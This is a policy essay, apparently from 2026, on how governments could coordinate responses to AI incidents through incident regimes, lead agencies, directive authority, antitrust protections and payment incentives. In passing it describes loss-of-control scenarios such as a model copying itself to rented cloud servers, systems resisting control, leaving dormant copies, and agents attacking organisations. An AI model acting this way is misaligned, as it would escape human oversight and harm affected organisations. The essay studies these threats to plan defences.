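Alejandro Ortega's *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems* (2025) focused on incidents rather than capabilities and replaced voluntary reports with legal duties. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to write a "national security case" arguing that the model did not pose an unacceptable threat. It would also have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of an incident, and the agency would then help change the company's security and safety procedures.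 Ortega modelled this on incident rules in nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. The agency would learn of incidents early, but it would mostly use its authority to prevent the next one, and the proposal deals with one developer at a time.

A design for an early-warning system, published in July 2026, acknowledges that no agency yet has the mandate to run such a system. The lack of a mandate is a problem throughout the American arrangements. The Force's planned reporting system may fill part of that gap, but Clayton's recommendations could equally assign the work to an existing department.

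A coordinator with a mandate would also need staff who understand the models. A report on government preparedness by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that this expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies (CNAS, 2025). Bringing in these experts during an emergency would be slow. Even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), and one of the main schemes for borrowing outside experts excludes people from for-profit companies.

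Two modest proposals in Congress would help. One of the Republican bills would have CISA test a scheme to bring in specialists from private companies, universities and national laboratories. An amendment proposed in the US House of Representatives (2026) would have the Defense Department rehearse AI crises and write plans for coordinating with developers and the operators of large computing clusters. Neither would settle who is in charge, but whoever led the response would have specialists to call on and a rehearsed plan.

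## How can one official be given authority over several organisations?

A coordinator can draw authority over other organisations from five sources, from weakest to strongest: the power to convene, access to information, agreements signed in advance, designation as the lead agency, and directive authority. Most working coordinators rely on several. No coordinator appears to have used the stronger ones against AI developers during an incident, so the best evidence comes from electricity, gas, shipping and disaster response, where officials have long had to direct organisations whose equipment they neither own nor operate.

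### Convening, information and agreements

Convening authority works fastest because it needs no legal process. A coordinator with an up-to-date contact list could have engineers from every company on one call within an hour, comparing what they have found. Convening works badly when a company refuses to take part, because the coordinator can only threaten to embarrass it, and that threat is weak while the public does not know the company is involved.

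In the first hours of an incident, a coordinator with a legal right to information could require every large developer to search its logs for a particular hostname and every responding organisation to preserve its records. But this only helps if somebody has collected the right data and understands it.

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people, shows how a coordinator over several organisations can fail. The Midwest had a *reliability coordinator*, an organisation that watches the electricity grid across several companies' territories. A joint US–Canadian task force found that alarm software at one company, FirstEnergy, had failed without the company's operators noticing. The coordinator's model of the grid was also faulty for much of the afternoon, and was working again only about two minutes before the cascade of failures started. By then, only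 cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and nobody had done that. This summer, OpenAI's responders were in a similar position to FirstEnergy's operators, and a coordinator reading the same alerts might have misread them too.

Organisations can also agree in advance how they will work together. American emergency services do this through *unified command*, which they use when an incident falls under more than one agency. Each agency sends a commander to the same command post. The commanders jointly set objectives, approve one plan for the next shift and appoint one operations chief to carry it out. Each agency keeps its legal authority and control of its own staff.

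This arrangement would suit AI developers because none would have to hand its systems to a rival. An agreement could also settle in advance questions that would take days to negotiate in a crisis, such as who may read whose logs and whether a victim's forensic team can use restricted models. However, no commander outranks the others. When they disagree, they normally defer to the agency with primary jurisdiction over the issue, but this doesn't resolve disagreements about jurisdiction. An agreement also binds only those who signed it. If a signatory breached it, a court might award damages years later, too late to get an engineer's help during the incident.

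British gas law deals well with companies that would rather not sign an agreement to cooperate. Under the Gas Safety (Management) Regulations 1996, several companies may move gas through a shared network only if it has a single *Network Emergency Coordinator* whose safety plan the Health and Safety Executive has accepted. The companies must cooperate with the coordinator. In a severe shortage, the coordinator can declare an emergency and have them cut off large industrial users to protect supplies to homes.

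A government could similarly make joining a response plan a condition of training the largest AI models or renting out the computers that run them. The gas coordinator is a less attractive example to follow. It is part of National Gas, which owns the main pipelines, so it knows the network well but belongs to one of the companies it directs. It has apparently never had to declare a national supply emergency, so nobody knows how well the companies would obey.

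### Designation as the lead agency

Designating a lead agency in advance avoids arguments over who is in charge and gives victims a single number to call. The designation matters mostly within government. Companies have no general duty to obey an agency just because it has been named the lead, and even other officials may resist if the title comes without legal powers.

When Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast on 29 August 2005, federal disaster law already provided for a *federal coordinating officer* in each affected state, who could assign relief work to other agencies and commit disaster funds. The National Response Plan, issued eight months earlier, had added a *principal federal official* to represent the Secretary of Homeland Security, but gave that official no authority over the coordinating officers.

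Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff appointed Michael Brown, the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), as principal federal official on 30 August, the day after Hurricane Katrina made landfall. The House select committee that investigated the response concluded that Chertoff should have appointed someone two days before landfall, and should have chosen someone who had completed the required training, which Brown had not. Brown could at least instruct the coordinating officers, because they worked for FEMA, but Vice Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard, who replaced him on 9 September, could not. The department eventually made Allen the coordinating officer for the affected states as well, which gave him the powers that the title of principal federal official lacked.

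Katrina's relief effort failed for many other reasons, including ruined communications and a shortage of supplies, so a single leader would not have made it succeed. But Congress did legislate in response to the confusion over who was in charge. Since 2006, the law has barred a principal federal official from directing the coordinating officer or replacing the command structure at the scene.

The Super Intelligence Force could have a milder version of this problem. It has separate committees for reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement, each under a different official, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. An attack by AI agents on a power company would involve all three. Clayton, who leads the task force, can presumably settle disputes between his deputies, but not between the task force and a department with its own statutory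 powers.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* for choosing the lead before a crisis. They start with a library of scenarios, such as an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud computers. For each scenario, they ask what a government would need to be able to do, whether it could do so in time without preparation, and whether anything else could take the place of that ability. Getting institutions to act together ranked near the top under most of their rules for setting priorities.

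Coordination looked much less valuable when the researchers counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions could do so in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model already in use. A coordinator therefore seems useful in many crises but needs someone who can shut systems down. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the researchers judged 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated to be indispensable, so a government that had most of them might still fail.

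These figures are very rough, and the researchers describe them as illustrative. They listed 65 capabilities but rated only those 13, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. Their recommendation to name a lead institution for each class of crisis is still sensible, because it would take little effort and could prevent another late appointment like Chertoff's. But the July attack was both a cyber-attack and a loss of control, so it would have had two leads. The plan would also need to specify who chooses between them.

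### Directive authority

After the 2003 blackout, Congress made the grid's reliability standards legally enforceable. A reliability coordinator can now instruct power plants, transmission operators and local distributors in its area, for example to cut demand before a line overloads. They must comply unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements, in which case they must tell the coordinator. Operators repeat spoken instructions back so the coordinator can catch misunderstandings. Violating a standard can bring a fine of more than $1 million a day.

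The rule on refusal would transfer well to AI. A developer could object that shutting down a model would disable a hospital's systems, but it would have to do so immediately and give a reason, which would make stalling harder. The grid coordinator's technical advantages would be harder to reproduce. The grid coordinator receives continuous data from every operator in its area, and the same physics governs all their equipment. An AI coordinator would have no instrument that shows what every developer's agents are doing, and each developer builds its infrastructure differently.

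Britain's maritime coordinator is a closer match because each emergency involves a different ship, owner and cargo. The post was created after the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground off Wales in 1996 and spilled about 72,000 tonnes of crude oil. Lord Donaldson, a retired senior judge, reviewed the command of such operations and recommended in 1999 that one person have ultimate control. That person is the Secretary of State's Representative for Maritime Salvage and Intervention, or SOSREP, who acts in the public interest, independently of the owner's commercial concerns. Ministers can replace SOSREP but are not supposed to interfere in decisions during an operation.

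SOSREP uses powers in the Merchant Shipping Act 1995, which apply when an accident endangers safety or risks significant pollution. SOSREP can give directions to the owner, the captain, the salvage company, and a harbour authority that is reluctant to shelter a leaking ship. If directions are not enough, the government can take control of the ship or sink it. Disobeying a direction is a crime, but people have a defence if they reasonably believed that obeying would seriously endanger life.

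In January 2007, the container ship *MSC Napoli* was at risk of breaking up while under tow in the English Channel. SOSREP decided to beach it in Lyme Bay, off the Devon coast, and the salvors did the work. Containers washed ashore and some local people were furious. If the owners, councils and ministers involved had needed to agree on a site, any of them would have had reasons to prefer another beach, and the ship might have broken up while they argued.

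A power like SOSREP's over harbours would be especially useful in an incident involving several developers. A harbour has usually done nothing wrong but controls something the response needs. A cloud host or rival developer could be in the same position, and the emergency powers in the pending American bills would not let an official require it to help. SOSREP's independence would also be useful, because Clayton reports to the president, and a developer that disliked one of his instructions could try to have the White House reverse it.

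### From criteria to handover

A coordinator with directive authority needs a procedure for activating its powers and giving them up. The procedure covers, in order, criteria, declaration, delegation, orders, appeal, expiry and handover to investigators.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs international coordination, most of which would also work for a national coordinator. An assessor takes them roughly in order:

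1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does the incident fall under an exclusion, such as military use?
3. Has a model assisted with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, have its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) been stolen, or has its developer lost control of it?
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that the assessor should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it?
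6. Does containment need other countries' help?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a wider weakness?

If the answer to the third question is "yes", the assessor escalates the incident immediately, even if nobody has found any harm. Otherwise, the answers determine whether the assessor escalates the incident, sends an alert or discards it. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real incidents and escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. Because they designed the framework themselves and this was a paper exercise, the results are better evidence of where the criteria are hard to apply than of how often they give the right answer.

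On these criteria, the July attack should have been escalated as soon as OpenAI found the compromised server, but its staff misread the evidence and nobody else had it. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers usually see a hazard first and have the least reason to report it. To apply the fourth criterion, assessors would also need to compare incidents across developers, and nobody has the combined data. Two companies could each dismiss a minor event without learning that the same flaw had caused both.

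The coordinator should therefore be able to act on the immediate triggers alone, and both victims and developers should be able to ask for a declaration. The thresholds in California's AI law, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, would have ruled out a response to the July attack. The EU's rules for financial firms are a better model for less severe incidents. They combine several modest thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

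The British gas coordinator can declare an emergency itself, whereas a US state governor normally has to ask the president to declare a major disaster. Letting the AI coordinator decide is faster but allows it to expand its own powers. One compromise would be for its declaration to lapse after 72 hours unless a minister or cabinet secretary confirms it.

The law will usually give the emergency powers to a minister or secretary, who should delegate them to the coordinator in writing before any incident. The delegation should also name deputies, because a coordinator who is asleep or on a flight can't sign an order.

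An order should identify the organisation, what it must achieve, the deadline and the evidence that will show it has complied. Companies can prepare for some orders in advance. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the trading halts on stock exchanges, for accidental losses of control. It reserves deliberate, escalating measures for systems that actively resist control, and recommends a formal authorisation procedure for them because they could include shutting down networks or power supplies. The paper is about catastrophes and does not cover how responders would detect them. In a smaller incident, a coordinator may not know at first whether the loss of control is accidental or the system is resisting, so it makes sense to begin with measures that are easy to reverse.

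A company must be able to appeal an order, but it would gain too much from delay if the appeal suspended the order. The usual solution is to make the company obey first and contest the order afterwards. British maritime law makes this fairer by compensating people who lose money because of an unnecessary or disproportionate order. An AI developer might value compensation more than a court victory months after its customers had left. The prospect of paying compensation would also give the government a reason to be careful.

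The coordinator's power to issue new orders should expire on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. It would be safer for existing restrictions to pass to the ordinary regulator than to lapse on the same date. The regulator would lift each restriction when the company shows that the danger has gone. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat puts responders back where they started, and a hostile system might have left dormant copies elsewhere.

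Finally, the coordinator should hand the incident over to investigators who took no part in the response. In Britain, the Marine Accident Investigation Branch examines the causes of accidents separately from SOSREP. The coordinator's first order in an AI incident should include a requirement to preserve evidence, because the fastest way to stop an agent may be to wipe the machine it runs on. The investigators should also receive a record of the coordinator's orders, because those orders may have made the incident worse.

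### Antitrust limits on joint action

Rival developers must also consider whether cooperation is legal. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But some agreements, including those to limit output, are normally illegal *per se*, which means the court does not consider the companies' justification.

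*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause in AI development could fall into the second category. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be a good defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused. Even if the federal government supports a pause, it cannot stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

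Most incident response carries much less antitrust risk, because hostnames, stolen credentials and descriptions of a flaw have little to do with prices or output. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expressly protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats or help one another respond. But the Act's original term ended in September 2025 and it has since depended on temporary renewals. It also does not cover AI incidents unrelated to cybersecurity.

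Companies may still hold back. Developers' employees frequently say their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason for limited collaboration, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The government's procedures for giving advance advice often take months, which is too slow to help during an incident.

The legal risk is greatest when companies stop something together. Suppose five developers' coding agents share a dangerous flaw, and a coordinator with only convening authority asks the developers to withdraw the agents for a week. If they agree to do so together, a customer could accuse them of restricting output. The coordinator's encouragement would not necessarily protect them. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials' tacit approval could not give oil companies immunity. The developers would be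 safer if the coordinator warned each of them separately and each made its own decision, because a violation requires an agreement.

Developers would be safest under an order because, as Felstead explains, obeying a binding legal requirement is not a conspiracy. The authority to give orders can therefore protect willing companies as well as compel reluctant ones, and a developer might privately prefer an order to a request.

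If the coordinator cannot give orders, section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a partial substitute. It lets the president, or an official acting for the president, approve *voluntary agreements* between competitors that help provide for the national defence. Companies can then adopt a *plan of action* for carrying out the agreement. The government applied section 708 to COVID-19, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the law's definition of national defence also covers protecting critical infrastructure. An agreement about AI attacks on power stations would probably qualify, but one about harmful chatbot advice might not.

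The protection has become weaker over time. The original Act of 1950 gave companies sweeping immunity, and the government approved 30 agreements within a year, including some with makers of tanks and artillery shells, according to White & Case (2020). In 1975, Congress replaced this immunity with a defence that a company can raise if it is sued, but the company has to prove that it qualifies. Amendments from 1991, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, also require the government to have authorised and actively supervised the agreement. The defence fails if the company's purpose was to violate antitrust law.

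Section 708 also gives a company sued for breach of contract a defence if the breach resulted mainly from emergency action under an approved agreement. A cloud host might need this defence if it cut off a paying customer whose agents were attacking someone else.

Setting up an agreement is slow. An official must find a potential direct threat to national defence, consult the companies and hold meetings under government supervision. The attorney general must also conclude that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. FEMA's agreement for medical supplies took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared COVID-19 a national emergency. A coordinator would therefore need an approved agreement before an incident, with plans of action ready for the likely types of response. The mechanism is in current use, though. In June 2026, a defence official said it would allow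 munitions suppliers to "essentially collude" on supply problems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act* (2026).

People disagree about whether developers need something broader. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist sees no need for one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is one of Clayton's deputies, says everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for regulation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports similar doubts from other current and former enforcers. It also reports that the Justice Department is considering new guidance.

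A bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July would protect information-sharing, assistance and coordinated delays aimed at addressing serious AI security risks. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to address those risks. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before coordinating a delay. The Just Security article is not a neutral source on the bill, since its writers had drafted an earlier proposal and their institute advised the bill's sponsors.

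Existing law mostly permits companies to exchange technical evidence, so the sceptics have the better argument on that point. They are less convincing about joint withdrawals, because a company that trusted an official's reassurance could still spend years in court. For incident response, a limited order or an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act would solve that problem without letting rivals coordinate their ordinary product releases. Neither would protect a company from competition law outside the United States.

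### Orders about results and orders about methods

A developer's engineers might accept all this and still object that an outsider can't safely command a system that only they understand. The objection is reasonable, because abruptly stopping a group of agents could leave a database half-changed or destroy the only record of what the agents were doing. A model's customers may also depend on it in ways the coordinator doesn't know about. If a system is resisting control, a clumsy intervention might warn it before responders have found all its copies.

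The coordinators in other industries largely avoid this problem by ordering an outcome and leaving the method to the experts. SOSREP can decide that a ship must go to a particular bay without telling the salvors how to rig the tow. A grid coordinator can tell a distributor to cut demand by a certain amount and let the distributor choose which circuits to disconnect. Clayton did something similar when he told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and prevent a recurrence, although MeriTalk mentions no deadline or test of success.

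OpenAI's experience in July suggests that orders about outcomes can also be more effective. If an official had ordered OpenAI to disconnect its compromised package server, the company would have complied, but the keys and code in the server's cache would still have been there for agents to use two weeks later. An order to ensure, and show by a deadline, that the agents could not reach any internal system would have forced OpenAI to look for other routes, though it might still have missed the cache.

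This approach works only if the coordinator can check the result. An outside engineer can at least partly test the claim "No agent from this evaluation can reach the internet" by examining network traffic, but has no comparable test for "The model is safe". A coordinator without its own technical staff would have to rely on the developer's experts to interpret the evidence, which would create a risk of capture.

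Sometimes a coordinator will have to specify a method. Two developers might each choose a reasonable way to contain their agents, but one could shut down a server that the other needs for tracing stolen credentials. The coordinator then has to decide who goes first. The coordinator may also need to step in when a developer has tried and failed, or refuses to try. The safest fallback is a crude measure that requires little knowledge of the model, such as having the cloud host disconnect the machines. This could be very disruptive, so the coordinator should normally first give the developer a short deadline to find something better.

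Directive authority is better for stopping things than for getting good work done. A coordinator can order a developer to disconnect its agents and check that it has complied. It could also order the developer to lend three engineers to a victim, but it would have trouble checking whether the developer had sent its least useful engineers.

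## How can money bring organisations into a joint response?

A coordinator that cannot order good work may be able to buy it. Whether an organisation accepts depends on the *participation condition*: its private benefit from joining the response, plus any payment, plus any penalty it avoids, must be at least as large as its cost. If *b* is the private benefit, *p* the payment, *f* the penalty for refusing and *c* the cost, the organisation joins when

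*b* + *p* + *f* ≥ *c*.

The smallest payment that works is therefore *c* − *b* − *f*, or nothing if that figure is negative.

The cost includes much more than wages, because a developer that joins may lose sales, reveal secrets to rivals or hand over evidence that someone later uses against it in court. The private benefit, *b*, is only what the organisation gains from its own participation. If others could contain the incident without it, it would get most of the benefit anyway, so *b* would be small.

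The economic theory behind such payments comes largely from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that members of a large group will not contribute to something that benefits them all unless each is separately punished for refusing or rewarded for contributing. He called these punishments and rewards *selective incentives* and said they must be worth more than the member's share of the cost, because one member's contribution to a large group makes no noticeable difference and so brings that member nothing in return. An AI incident usually involves only a few developers, and each may gain noticeably from its own participation, so a payment may only have to cover the part of a developer's cost that exceeds this gain. Olson thought groups this small might cooperate without any incentive, but said that theory could not predict whether they would.

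### An example with three developers

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, must all act to contain an incident, and everyone else would gain $200 million if they succeeded.

| Developer | Cost | Private benefit | Least payment | Least payment if refusing brings a penalty of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40 | 15 | 25 | 0 |
| Birch | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Cedar | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 55 | 27 | 29 | 0 |

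The response is worthwhile because it costs 55 and brings benefits of 227. But without payment, Alder would lose 25 by joining and Birch would lose 4, so both would refuse. A coordinator that knew everyone's costs and benefits could bring in all three developers for 29.

In practice, the coordinator would not know each developer's shortfall. Alder's cost depends on its own systems and customers, and Alder has a reason to exaggerate it. If the coordinator knew only that nobody's shortfall was above 25, it could offer 25 to each developer, for a total of 75. Birch would get 21 more than it needed, and Cedar would get 25 for something it would have done anyway. A coordinator in a hurry might still reasonably make this offer, because 75 is a good price for a public gain of 200. But a fund of 50 would not cover it, even though 50 is well above the 29 that the developers actually need.

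### Holdouts

Now suppose everyone knows that the fund holds 100. If Birch accepts 4 and Cedar joins for nothing, 96 is left. Alder can hold out for up to 96, because the response fails without it and the public would still gain more than it paid. Alder's price then depends on the size of the fund rather than on its own cost. If the fund held only 29, Alder could get at most 25.

The figure of 96 is an upper limit. If the coordinator offered 50, Alder would be 25 better off accepting than refusing, so its threat to refuse would be partly a bluff. A coordinator with plenty of time could call that bluff, but one dealing with an attack in progress probably could not.

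Birch and Cedar could hold out too. If each developer demanded 50, their demands would total 150 against a fund of 100, and a response worth far more than it cost might never happen. Olson warned that when a group needs unanimous participation, any single holdout has "extraordinary bargaining power". Since every member can hold out, he expected such groups to bargain more and to be less likely to act together. He thought holdouts were much less common in groups that could manage without some of their members.

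A coordinator can therefore weaken holdouts by finding substitutes. If a cloud host could disconnect Alder's agents for 35, Alder could not demand more than 35. In July, after commercial providers' filters had blocked its requests, Hugging Face ran an open-weight model instead. Nothing suggests that those providers, or any other company, held out for money in July, so the danger remains theoretical for AI.

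Keeping the fund's balance secret would also help, but public funds can rarely do this, and legislators ought to know how much an official can spend. A published limit on payments to any one organisation would have a similar effect. With a limit of 30, Alder could get at most 5 more than it needed. But if Alder's true shortfall turned out to be 35, the coordinator could not pay enough to bring it in.

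Legal authority can replace payment altogether. Joining would cost Alder 40 and bring it a private benefit of 15, a net cost of 25, so a penalty of 30 for refusing would lead it to join without payment. A penalty of 10 combined with a payment of 15 would be just enough. The penalty has to be credible, though. If Alder thought it had an even chance of escaping punishment, the penalty would have to be 50 to have the same effect as a certain penalty of 25.

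If the coordinator pays Alder to cooperate, the public covers Alder's shortfall, whereas the threat of a penalty leaves Alder to cover it. The penalty seems fairer if Alder's model caused the incident. It is harder to defend if Alder was not at fault but has the only engineers who can repair a competitor's mistake.

### When small payments backfire

Money sometimes replaces the willingness an organisation already has, although the participation condition treats it as an addition. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 50 questions from a psychometric test. Every student received 60 shekels for turning up, when a shekel was worth a little under 30 US cents. The students were in four groups of 40. One group got nothing more, and the other three got 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

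Students with no payment per answer averaged 28.4 correct answers. Those paid 0.1 shekels per answer averaged 23.1, those paid 1 shekel averaged 34.7, and those paid 3 shekels averaged 34.1. The researchers found a similar dip when 90 pairs of high-school students collected money door to door for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised 1% of what they collected averaged 154 and those promised 10% averaged 219, so even the larger payment did no better than no payment.

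A coordinator could easily make the mistake of offering a payment so small that it reduces cooperation. Gneezy and Rustichini told 53 students that they would earn 1 shekel for each correct answer by a test-taker, and asked whether they wanted to give the test-taker 0.1 shekels of it. Forty-six chose to pay, which on average would have left them with less money because their test-taker would have got fewer answers right than one who was offered nothing.

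This evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. The difference between no payment and the small payment was only marginally significant in both experiments (*p* = 0.09 and 0.10). Much of that difference came from people who made almost no effort. Eleven students in the 0.1-shekel group scored below 16, compared with six in the unpaid group, and the difference was not significant without them. *Don’t pay the highly motivated too much* (Dorner and Lancsar, 2023) reports an experiment with members of the general public that supported, on average, a different rule, "pay, but not too much".

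Companies also differ from students. A large developer's board might ignore a small payment, but it is unlikely to feel insulted. The effect seems more likely among volunteers who maintain free software or moderate a small website, many of whom do it out of a sense of duty. Offering one of them $200 for a lost weekend could well be worse than thanking them and covering their expenses.

Small penalties can increase the behaviour they are meant to deter. In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied parents who were late to collect their children from ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Late collections at those centres rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16 while the fine was in force, and stayed high in the four weeks after the centres dropped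 it. There was no such rise at the other four centres.

One explanation is that parents had previously worried about an unspecified consequence, such as losing their child's place, and took the fine as a sign that nothing worse would happen. AI companies could react in the same way. When Clayton told Anthropic in October to help the organisations that its agents had affected, the company could not know what would happen if it refused. If the law had set a $100,000 fine for refusing, the company might have thought it could afford to refuse. A coordinator would do better with a penalty large enough to satisfy the participation condition, or with no fixed penalty.

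### Ways of paying

Nobody appears to have tested different ways of paying for help in an AI incident, but the participation condition gives a rough idea of how each would work.

Reimbursement covers some or all of an organisation's documented costs after it has done the work. Refunding 62.5% of costs would give Alder the 25 it needs, Birch 6.25 and Cedar about 3.1. The total of roughly 34.4 is less than half the cost of offering everyone 25, because developers with small costs receive small payments. However, the coordinator has to be able to check the claims. Wages and cloud bills are fairly easy to audit, but lost sales and the value of a revealed secret are not. Reimbursement also arrives too late for organisations that cannot afford to do the work first.

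Published fixed rates, such as a set fee for a day of an engineer's time, avoid arguments about invoices. They also protect the coordinator from organisations that hold out for more money, because it can truthfully say it has no power to pay more. But a rate that is generous for most engineers may be far too low for one of the few people who understand a particular model. If the rate does not cover an organisation's net loss from taking part, the organisation will decline or send whoever it can most easily spare.

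With an advance retainer, the coordinator pays an organisation to be available and settles the terms before any incident. At that stage nobody knows which organisations will be indispensable, so they have less power to hold out for better terms. A small forensics firm could also use the income to hire staff, which it could not do with a promise of reimbursement. However, the coordinator pays even in years without an incident and may discover during an emergency that the firm isn't ready. Unannounced drills would help, as would a clause requiring firms to return the money if they fail to turn up.

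Prizes are useful when nobody knows who can solve a problem, such as finding the flaw that let a group of agents escape. An organisation with a 20% chance of winning a prize of 100 should value that chance at about 20, if it can afford to lose. A prize makes less sense when only one company holds the necessary logs, because the coordinator could pay that company directly. Prizes can also discourage organisations from sharing information. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out their connection in July by comparing credentials, and they might have been more guarded if only one could have won a prize for it.

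A loan helps an organisation that is willing to join but short of cash. It would do little for Alder, which would still lose almost 25 after repaying it. But a small host might have to replace its servers months before its insurer or the responsible party paid for them. A loan could decide whether that host joins, and the coordinator could lend the money again once the host repaid it.

The best arrangement for most incidents is probably to put specialists on retainer and reimburse everyone else at published rates, which would leave little to bargain over in an emergency. The coordinator could keep a small reserve for unforeseen costs, and only that reserve would need to be fully discretionary.

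### Inducements other than cash

Legal protection lowers the cost of joining. Suppose the legal risk of sharing its logs accounts for 20 of Alder's cost of 40. If the law removed that risk, Alder's shortfall would fall from 25 to 5, and the coordinator could bring in all three developers for 9 instead of 29.

Such protection may deprive a victim of the right to sue or a regulator of evidence. A narrow rule would avoid most of this harm. It could stop prosecutors and litigants from using the copy of the logs that a company gave to responders, while still letting them demand the same logs from the company in the ordinary way. This would reduce Alder's legal risk less than full immunity would, but helping would at least not make the company's position worse.

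Lending computing power and staff is useful when an organisation wants to respond but lacks the means. A victim without the hardware to run its own model could respond faster with access to a government computing cluster than with a grant to rent machines. The organisation also cannot easily divert borrowed computing power or staff to another purpose.

For large developers, government business may be a stronger inducement than either. Mengesha suggests that companies with better response plans could qualify for government contracts, public computing power or lighter regulation. Companies could also post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act once an event met the triggers in their own plans. In the three-developer example, a bond of 25 would have the same effect on Alder as a penalty of 25.

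Some of these rewards are better than others. Eligibility for government contracts matters only to companies that want them, and officials may be reluctant to exclude a supplier they depend on. Lighter regulation is the least attractive reward, because a company good at cleaning up after accidents may not be good at preventing them. Mengesha also acknowledges that companies might file detailed plans they are unable or unwilling to carry out. It would be safer to base most of the reward on how they perform in drills and real incidents.

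Public recognition would cost the coordinator almost nothing. Olson thought that cooperation in small groups depends on members noticing one another's contributions, and that a group can encourage cooperation by publicising those contributions. After each incident, the coordinator could publish what it had asked of each organisation and how long each took to respond. Large developers that compete on their reputation for safety would probably care about that record.

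### What would $100 million buy?

For the largest AI developers, $100 million is about a day's revenue or less. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal article republished as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $100 million every 17.5 hours. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also citing unnamed sources, had put its annual revenue near $70 billion in September, which would make it 12.5 hours. The lower figure seems more reliable, because OpenAI's chief financial officer has put revenue at close to $50 billion at the end of September.

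Annualised revenue is partly a projection. Actual third-quarter revenue was $10 billion at OpenAI and about $17 billion at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At those rates, OpenAI took about 22 hours to bring in $100 million and Anthropic about 13, although the two companies count revenue differently.

High revenue does not mean that a developer has money to spare. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). But $100 million would make little difference to a company losing that much. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports a projected cash burn that averages more than $120 million a day.

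These comparisons slightly understate what the fund could do, because it would only have to cover the shortfall on a particular task. Lending a victim three engineers for a fortnight might cost OpenAI around $100,000. Withdrawing a product that earns a tenth of its revenue would cost about $96 million a week at the November rate, not counting customers who never came back. A $100 million fund could therefore easily pay for favours that OpenAI can afford to do for nothing, but it would run out after about a week of the kind of sacrifice for which OpenAI would want compensation.

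The penalties in the pending American bills look small compared with OpenAI's revenue. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $10 million a day is about 7% of the company's daily revenue, and the AI Kill Switch Act's $20 million is about 15%. A product that earned a tenth of OpenAI's revenue would bring in nearly $14 million a day, so the company could find it cheaper to pay the FRONTIER Act's fine than to withdraw the product. The threat of prison for wilful violators would probably be a stronger deterrent.

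Cash would matter much more to small organisations, whose costs the fund could easily cover. Some cannot afford to take part even when it would be worthwhile. Someone who maintains a popular open-source package in their spare time may have to turn down paid work to fix a flaw that agents are exploiting. A small hosting company may need to keep damaged servers untouched for investigators when it would rather wipe them and get its customers back online. The moderator who spent months deleting agents' pages from the German wiki presumably had no budget for it.

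Outside evaluators need income that does not depend on the developer they are examining. METR took no payment for investigating the July attack, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. A coordinator could pay for that access instead, which would leave evaluators less indebted to the developer.

If small organisations needed $50,000 each on average, $100 million would support 2,000 of them. Most incidents would involve far fewer, so a much smaller fund might be enough. But the coordinator would have to pay quickly, because a grant that takes three months to approve would not help a maintainer who has to decide that night whether to cancel the next day's work.

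### Has anyone proposed an inducement fund for AI?

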